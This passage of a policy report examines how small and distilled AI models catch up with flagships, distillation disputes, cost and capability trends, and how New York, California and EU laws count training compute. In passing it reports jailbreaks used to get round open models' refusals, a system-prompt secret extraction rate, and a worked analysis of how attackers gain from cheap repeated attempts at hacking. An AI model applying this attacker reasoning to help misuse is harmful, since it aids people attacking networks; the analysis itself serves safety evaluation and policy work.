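The inference about capability is well founded in biology, because the smaller model knows much less and even the fine-tuned larger model fell short on repairing faulty laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the two models are nearly equal at coding, so the inference rests more on the larger model's distance from the threshold than on the difference in size. Neither the ordinary nor the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided, and a model with similar coding skills would be unlikely to do much better. Still, gpt-oss-20b is cheaper to fine-tune and easier to run, so an attacker with little money might choose it. Testing it directly would have settled the question.

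The last row of the table shows why OpenAI needed to test behaviour on both models. If a company told gpt-oss-20b to keep a phrase secret, users could trick it about a third of the time, nearly four times as often as with gpt-oss-120b.

### Distillation without the teacher's permission

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on the outputs of its own model, R1, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss models itself. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. When a model is distilled without permission, the company that knows the original best has no part in making the distilled version.

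In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through evidence such as IP addresses and payment patterns. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

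Further accusations followed in June, when Anthropic named Alibaba, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, who regards distillation as a common industry technique and the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It is not known how much Chinese models owe to distillation. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out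 that the disclosures do not measure this.

The agencies allege that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3 themselves. If so, the six small models were distilled from a model that was itself trained by distillation. DeepSeek says that V3's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining. This account covers only pretraining and OpenAI's models, so it does not address whether DeepSeek used Claude or other American models in later stages, which is a large part of what the agencies and Anthropic allege.

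Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. This is certain for filters and account monitoring. It is plausible for refusals, because the alleged campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, where Claude would seldom have had reason to refuse. But Anthropic published no tests of the resulting models, and a company that distils Claude can still add its own safety training.

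Nobody is well placed to document such a student. The teacher's developer doesn't control the student and may not know which outputs were used to train it. The student's developer has the model and the training data, but naming the teacher would mean admitting that it broke the teacher's terms of use. New York's law on frontier models includes a clause on distillation, but anyone applying it to a secret student would first have to prove which model was the teacher.

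The evidence comes from outsiders, mostly when the weights are open. Examples include China Unicom's tests of R1's distilled models and OpenAI's gpt-oss model card. To find out whether gpt-oss-120b would make open models more dangerous, OpenAI ran its biology tests on a newer version of R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. On most of the tests, at least one of the three came close to OpenAI's own fine-tuned model. OpenAI used jailbreaks to get around the three models' refusals but did not fine-tune them or let them browse the web, so the scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them.

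## How small models catch up: capability density, price and repeated attempts

DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o at competition maths eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If small models usually catch up with flagships that quickly, a danger that a developer finds in its flagship could be present in much cheaper models within about a year. To measure this catching up, researchers have counted parameters, compared release dates and tracked prices.

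### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure called capability density. They compare a model with a reference series, a set of models of increasing size trained in the same way. The density ρ is the number of parameters the reference series would need to match the model's score, N̂, divided by the model's actual number of parameters, N:

ρ = N̂ / N

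A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

It takes two steps to find N̂. Xiao and colleagues first trained a series of small models, the largest with 828 million parameters, and measured their loss on benchmark questions, meaning how badly they predicted the correct answers. They fitted this curve to the results:

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

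Here D is the number of tokens in the training data, and a, b, α and β are constants. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a loss into a benchmark score. For this step they used finished models, because the small ones scored little better than chance. To find N̂ for a new model, they work backwards from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of parameters, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

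The paper's example compares Mistral-7B, released on 27 September 2023, with MiniCPM-2.4B, released 127 days later. The newer model did about as well with 35% of the parameters. Since N̂ is about the same for both, MiniCPM's density is about 2.9 times Mistral's (1/0.35).

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models. They used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, maths and coding. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some of the 2024 models reached about 3. The highest density at any time t, in days, roughly followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

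ln ρ_max = At + B

With A at about 0.0073, density doubles every ln 2/A = 95 days. The headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007. At either rate, a year later a developer could match a given score with less than a tenth of the parameters.

Much of the gain came from more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A small model trained on that much text needs fewer parameters than an older model with the same score, but the reduction in training compute is smaller than the reduction in parameters. Several laws base their thresholds on training compute.

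Shrinking a large model did not usually raise its density. Xiao and colleagues looked at five models made by pruning or distilling a larger one, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspected that the others had too little training after compression. All five were base models, so the finding doesn't cover reasoning models like DeepSeek's students, which gained a great deal from distillation.

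### Doubts about the doubling time

The five benchmarks are public, and a model that has seen similar questions in training will appear denser than it is. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and left out chat models partly to avoid it, but many developers now also add question-and-answer data during pretraining. They also note that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Another weakness is that their largest reference model for the loss curve had fewer than a billion parameters, so an N̂ of 12 billion requires extrapolating the curve to about fifteen times that model's size.

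Other estimates of progress are slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, which imply that the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. They measure computing or its cost instead of parameters, so they don't directly contradict the 3.3-month figure, but they are a reason for caution about using it to forecast how fast small models improve in general. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the density research, according to Tsinghua University. Two researchers who write as Benjamin and Lawrence still call the original paper "very suspect" but have not given their reasons.

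For most of the models in this report, nobody outside the developer can calculate density, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose parameter counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tried to infer the counts from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly. An early version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. When Benjamin and Lawrence corrected the scoring and removed flawed questions, the same method gave about 1.5 trillion, and they did not trust that figure either. For models like Haiku, Flash and Luna, outsiders have to rely on test scores, release dates and prices.

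### How far small models lag behind

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7 months on two sets of difficult exam questions, and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two unlabelled answers.

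Epoch AI's data contains several near matches on GPQA Diamond, the postgraduate-level science questions:

| Model that fits on one card | Parameters | Score | Earlier flagship | Score | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 billion | 47% | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 57.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 60% | 7 |
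| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 74% | o1 | 75% | 7 |

Phi-4's results also show that a single benchmark can be misleading. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions, but its LMArena rating (1,258) was lower than that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (1,275), which is 18 months older. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest.

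Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer cards dates from August 2025. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, many of them far too large for a gaming computer. In May 2026 it estimated that these models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For hacking, it found a lag of six to seven months in October.

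Two other groups got similar results for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Models that fit on a gaming card must lag at least this long on the same tests, because the best of them can't be better than the best open model of any size.

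But models have kept improving on fixed hardware. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The top score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 two years later. Hugging Face describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The latest model also fits only because its weights are stored at very low precision, so part of the gain comes from better compression of a large model.

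A developer's own smaller models can catch up with its larger ones faster than open models do. Claude Haiku 4.5 roughly matched Sonnet 4 at coding five months after Sonnet 4's release, and Gemini 3.6 Flash beat the five-month-old Gemini 3.1 Pro on every benchmark Google published for both.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Customers pay per token, whatever the model's size. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These figures understate the fall in the price of a given level of ability, because the models sold in each tier also improve.

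Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured that price more directly in *The Price of Progress*, multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. The token count matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use a great many. They estimated that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science and maths fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the models that offered the best value at the time. The data on fixing software bugs suggested a similar rate but included only 19 models.

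Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that greater use of distillation may be one reason for the faster fall in the highest band. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better methods, including better training data and distillation.

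Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. To solve about 27% of them, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed five million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher token price, the cost had fallen to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI's earlier estimates were much higher, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the task, but they didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and the fastest falls were recent.

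If prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, a task that costs $1,000 with today's flagship would cost $100 to $200 next year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. So the newest flagship can become more expensive to use even as the price of last year's flagship abilities falls.

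A model can also be cheap without being small. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which keeps costs down by using only some of the parameters for each token. In Li's tests, the total number of parameters predicted such models' factual knowledge better than the number active at a time did. A model sold as the cheap member of a family could therefore have a large store of knowledge, and customers couldn't tell from the price.

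### What small models still lack

Better training can make a small model reason well, but the model's size still limits how many facts it can store. Research that Li cites suggests that language models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits each, 8 billion parameters could hold at most 2 gigabytes of facts, and a trillion parameters 250 gigabytes. The real figures are lower because the same parameters also handle language and reasoning.

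Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from easy general knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li then used 100 models with known release dates to check whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge had followed the density trend, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It actually rose by 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

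Benjamin and Lawrence checked an earlier version of this work and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, but they still found no improvement over time in any of their checks. They disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the density trend, because Xiao and colleagues had not measured recall of rare facts. The two findings can both be true, since small models have improved quickly at maths and code while barely improving at recall, the area where o4-mini was furthest behind o3.

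This should slow small models down most in biology, where a user may need details that appear in only a few papers. Web access reduces the disadvantage, as it apparently did for o3 on faulty laboratory protocols. But searching helps less with knowledge that is rarely written down, and the model has to search for the right things.

Long tasks are another weakness. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and found V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already below the frontier at release. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the study, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it used fewer simulated networks.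 It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

Epoch AI's February article similarly argues that a model below some number of parameters probably can't be a strong general agent, however well it is distilled. It also argues that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. It offers no measurements for either claim, and nobody knows what the minimum size would be. If there is a minimum, it may be lower than one might have guessed, since Anthropic now recommends Haiku 5.5, a small model, for browser use.

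Few tests directly compare dangerous capability across model sizes. UK AISI compared open models with closed ones, but both groups included very large models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The closest comparisons are between models in the same family. On OpenAI's hacking challenges, o3's lead over o4-mini grew with difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna ranked in order of size. All three GPT-5.6 models still reached the High threshold.

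Anthropic's decisions about safeguards give another rough measure of the lag. It released Opus 4.1 with ASL-3 protections in August 2025. Fourteen months later, in October 2026, it treated Haiku 5.5 as having reached the corresponding chemical and biological threshold. That gap is longer than most of the lags on ordinary benchmarks, but it depends on when Anthropic released each model and how cautious it was, as well as on what the models could do.

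### Repeated attempts

A weaker model can make up for some of its disadvantage by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a small model succeeds 10% of the time and costs $0.10 per attempt, while a larger one succeeds 30% of the time and costs $1. For $1, an attacker could make ten attempts with the small model and have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 30% for a single attempt with the larger model. At these prices, the small model would need a success rate of only about 3.5% to match the larger model's 30% chance for $1.

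This only works if the attacker can recognise a success. If all ten answers look equally plausible and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of success is still 10%. Checking can also cost more than the attempts. If checking each answer costs $0.90, ten attempts with the small model cost $10 and give a 65% chance of success. Five attempts with the larger model cost $9.50 and give an 83% chance, so the larger model is now both cheaper and more likely to succeed.

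Attempts are not usually independent either. A model may fail at a task every time for the same reason, such as not knowing a necessary fact. Suppose the 10% is an average, and the model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Ten attempts then give a 45% chance of success on a randomly chosen task instead of 65%. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing. Putting an average success rate into the formula never underestimates the chance of success, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p.

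Repeated attempts are most likely to help in hacking, because an attacker can often run an exploit on a copy of the target software and see whether it works. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its hacking index, had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped. Cheap attempts are worth much less in biology, because a protocol may take weeks of laboratory work to check, and failures use up materials and can attract attention.

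An attack on a live network is somewhere in between. GPT-5.5 finished UK AISI's simulated attack in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 20% and its attempts are independent, six attempts give it a 74% chance of at least one success, slightly better than Sol's 70% in a single attempt. Terra, which is cheaper and about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, might do the same. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert defenders who then block any further ones.

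An attacker can also use more tokens on one long attempt. Lyptus Research's study measured a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a person, at which the model's success rate falls to a set level, usually 50%. GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. However, GPT-5.3-Codex is a frontier model, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 shows that a larger budget doesn't always help.

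Testing every model size with the same number of attempts or tokens can make a safety report underestimate the cheaper model, because an attacker with a fixed budget can afford more of both with that model. Results at equal cost would show what an attacker could do with that budget, provided that the developer also includes the cost of checking the answers.

### How many people use smaller models

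Developers often make smaller variants the default for free users or build them into widely available products, as OpenAI evidently did with GPT-5.6 Luna and Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. This suggests that small models handle a large share of conversations, perhaps most, but public figures on how many people use each size are lacking.

Epoch AI argues that open-weight models that can run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. This is an estimate of potential users. Far fewer people own a $2,500 graphics card or have a reason to set up a model at home, and developers can't count how many people run copies of the weights they publish.

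The number of users matters most for everyday failures, such as bad medical advice or deleted files, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. A small model that fails half as often per conversation as a flagship but handles ten times as many conversations will cause five times as many failures. Catastrophic misuse may take only one capable attacker, so that risk depends more on what the model can do, what it costs and whether its safeguards hold than on how many ordinary users it has.

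## What the law counts: New York, California and the European Union

Lawmakers in New York, California and the European Union chose training compute as the main test of which models need safety documentation. A distilled model can do much of what its teacher model does with a small fraction of the training compute, so a law that covers the teacher may not cover the distilled model. In 2025, New York's legislature wrote a clause to close this gap, but removed it nine months later.

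### New York's clause on distilled models

The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Under the version it passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could be a frontier model in either of two ways:

- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million
- its developer made it by distilling a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million

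The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This covers training on both the larger model's probabilities and its written answers. Pruning is not covered unless the developer then trains the pruned model to imitate the original. The capabilities condition is harder to apply, because the act gave no way to decide whether a pair such as o3 and o4-mini is "similar". o4-mini came close to o3 on many tests but was far behind on factual recall.

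Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices. A developer could therefore leave out the cost of failed runs and, probably, the cost of generating training data with the teacher model beforehand.

The duties fell only on "large developers", companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Distilled models counted towards that total, so 20 distillations at just over $5 million each would have been enough to pass the threshold. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. It also had to record its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but it did not have to publish the results. For a distilled model, the clause would have required testing and record-keeping but no public system card.

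The New York State Senate's first print of the act, from March 2025, was stricter. It had no $5 million minimum for distilled models, so a company that was already a large developer would have had to comply for every distilled model with capabilities similar to its flagship's, however little the distillation cost. The company would also have had to hire an independent auditor and report its total compute cost to the attorney general each year. The legislature dropped the audit and cost-reporting requirements before it passed the bill.

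### Arguments over the clause

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the act, defended the clause in *The RAISE Act*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said it was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He did not want the law to apply only to the companies that first reached a dangerous level of capability and miss others, especially overseas, that reached it by training on those companies' models. Without the clause, he said, the law would not cover anything like DeepSeek.

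Bores said, however, that the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that first caught public attention. The clause required the teacher to be a frontier model, and he believed that the OpenAI model DeepSeek's was distilled from fell below 10^26 operations. The clause was meant to cover later models distilled from larger teachers.

Few models would have qualified in 2025. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many existing distillations had cost more than $5 million. Its answer was probably none, with Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It also predicted that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be spending over $5 million on a distillation. These are an AI model's guesses, since developers don't publish the costs, but they fit Bores's view that the act would apply to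 around ten companies.

Opponents said the clause would reach much further. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, from the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the $5 million figure would bring in far more developers than the headline threshold suggested. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, called the clause a "trap" for startups and gave the example of a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation. But that company could not have spent $100 million on compute, so it would not have been a large developer under the act as passed. Although its model would have counted as a frontier model, the model would not have created any duties for the company.

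Eden's point about foreign companies is stronger. The act applied to any frontier model operating in New York, and Bores expected this to include a Chinese model offered through an app store. But if the developer has no presence in the United States, the state has no practical way to obtain its records or collect a fine. The clause would have been easiest to enforce against American companies distilling their own flagship models.

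The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, objected to any use of compute, calling the number of operations a bad proxy for risk because smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. The rise in capability density supports this point, which is a good argument against relying on a compute threshold alone. But the distillation clause was the only part of the definition that could apply to a capable small model below the threshold, so the objection is a poor argument against that clause.

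### How the clause disappeared

Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole act with the text of SB 53, California's new law on frontier models. The replacement omitted the distillation clause, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained, "They just let China off the hook." This was probably an exaggeration, because the clause would have had limited power over DeepSeek.

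Hochul signed the original act on 19 December after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

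New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the old article, including its distillation clause, and replaces it with one that has a single definition of a frontier model and no rule on distillation. It also moves the starting date to 1 January 2027. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so on a literal reading the distillation clause was in force for eight days.

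The amendment brought New York close to California on most points:

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | over 10^26 operations and $100 million | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | covered above $5 million | no separate rule | no separate rule |
| Developers with the fullest duties | over $100 million spent on frontier compute | over $500 million in annual revenue | over $500 million in annual revenue |
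| Results of risk assessments | keep records | publish a summary | publish a summary |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | yes | no | no |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

New York's amendment removed the ban and most of the penalty, and added a requirement for a public summary of each frontier model's risk assessments. It also widened the definition in one respect, by removing the $100 million cost condition. Under that condition, as computing gets cheaper, a developer might have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and not been covered by the law.

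### What California and New York require

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It and the amended RAISE Act require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give:

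- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card. Both laws let it remove material to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it explains the redactions where it can.

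Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, certain serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Most behavioural results in a system card are unrelated to these risks. A developer could comply without publishing how often jailbreaks succeed, or how often the model makes up facts or refuses harmless questions, unless it had used those results to assess a catastrophic risk.

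The developer also helps decide when a changed model needs a new report. Its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial, and neither law sets a numerical threshold. A large company could reasonably treat a routine update as minor even if the update made the model much easier to jailbreak.

These duties apply model by model, not to the company as a whole. If OpenAI or Anthropic trains a small model with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither state requires a transparency report for it, even though the company must publish one for its flagship model. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, so a false claim about a smaller one would be illegal only if it broke some other law.

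The required contents do not include training compute, so a reader of a system card for Haiku, Flash or Luna usually can't tell whether the developer had to publish the information or chose to.

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That office can also make rules under the act, so it might clarify how developers should count compute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models.

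Federal action could still weaken these laws. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the president's later policy framework calls for overriding state laws on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

### Whether a student inherits its teacher's compute

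The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that major AI companies routinely distil their own best models. She gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example, citing Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean. Whether the law counts a teacher's compute towards its student's total determines whether nearly all such models are frontier models or only a few.

Both state laws count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the total as cumulative. So if a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the finished model exceeds the threshold.

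Under this rule, a pruned model's compute probably includes its flagship's, because the pruned model is a modified version of the flagship. On the natural reading, a student model's compute does not include its teacher's if the student has its own starting weights, because its developer has not modified the teacher.

The argument that a student is "trained using" all the computing that made its training possible, including the teacher's, has two weaknesses. First, this reading has no obvious limit, since most training data now contains some text written by earlier models. Second, New York legislators added a separate clause for distilled models and then repealed it. Adding the clause suggests that they did not think the general definition covered such models, and a New York court could take the repeal as a sign that they meant to leave them out.

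When a student model starts from another model's weights, the compute used to train that other model counts toward the student's total. For DeepSeek's distilled models, the total would include Alibaba's or Meta's pretraining but not R1's training.

Under these readings, a developer could make two equally capable small models from its flagship, one by pruning it and one by distilling it into a new network, and need a transparency report only for the pruned one.

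### A worked count

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

A student with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

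This is 3.6% of California's threshold and 36% of the European Union's, which is 10^25. The developer would have to train a student of this size on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and 556 trillion to reach California's. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which both state laws count, but reinforcement learning would have to use almost 1.8 times as much compute as pretraining to bring this student up to 10^25.

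For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters active for each token. V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters in total, but DeepSeek reports that 37 billion are active for each token and that pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than for the example student. Unless R1's later training used far more compute than its pretraining, R1 was below all these thresholds, and its students would not have met New York's original clause because their teacher was not a frontier model.

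Now suppose the example student has a teacher with 500 billion active parameters, which its developer trained on 40 trillion tokens. The teacher's own training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. When it writes or scores text it makes predictions without learning from them, so it uses about two operations per parameter per token. The student's total depends on how much of the teacher's work counts:

| What counts | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California and New York)? |
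|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 3.6 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Plus the teacher writing 1 trillion tokens | 4.6 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Plus, instead, the teacher processing all 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Plus, instead, the teacher's own training | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

The third row covers distillation from probabilities, in which the teacher has to process every token the student learns from. In this example, the student crosses the European threshold once the teacher has processed about 6.4 trillion tokens. If the teacher's own training isn't counted, the student would cross California's threshold only after the teacher had processed about 96 trillion.

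New York's old clause would have produced a different result. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the student's training takes 2.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.25 million. The clause applied above $5 million, so it would have covered the student if the student was similar enough to its teacher. At $2 an hour, training costs exactly $5 million and the clause would not have applied. These prices are illustrative, but at $2.50 an hour the clause would have applied at less than a twentieth of the compute that California requires.

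### The European Union's compute rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The EU also counts more of the compute used to develop a model. One of the act's recitals, which are passages that explain how to read its rules, lists synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning as part of the total. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also include the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. A teacher's written answers are synthetic data, so the second row of the table is the right count for a student that learns from a trillion tokens of them. The third row is probably right for distillation from probabilities. The teacher may be processing existing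 text in that case, but the purpose of the processing is to improve the student, which is the recital's general test.

The recital does not mention the teacher's training. But it only lists examples, so a regulator could argue that a company should also count that training if it trained the teacher mainly to produce students. The argument would be weak for a flagship that the company also sells, so the fourth row is unlikely to be the European count for an ordinary small variant.

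The guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model, after its main pretraining run, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A pruned version of a flagship could therefore fall under the flagship's obligations, whereas a student model with its own large pretraining run looks like a new model.

A different rule applies when a company modifies someone else's model. The company normally becomes responsible for the model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen would have been far below that threshold. Even at 10,000 tokens each, its 800,000 examples come to only 8 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained the largest Qwen 2.5 models on 18 trillion. A third party can therefore change a small model's behaviour considerably without taking on a provider's full duties.

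The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, its number of users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The Commission might use this power for a cheap model that millions of people use. California and New York have no equivalent power.

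### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it would not apply to the example student if only the student's own training counted. But training a model with 100 billion active parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. Some smaller variants are probably that large.

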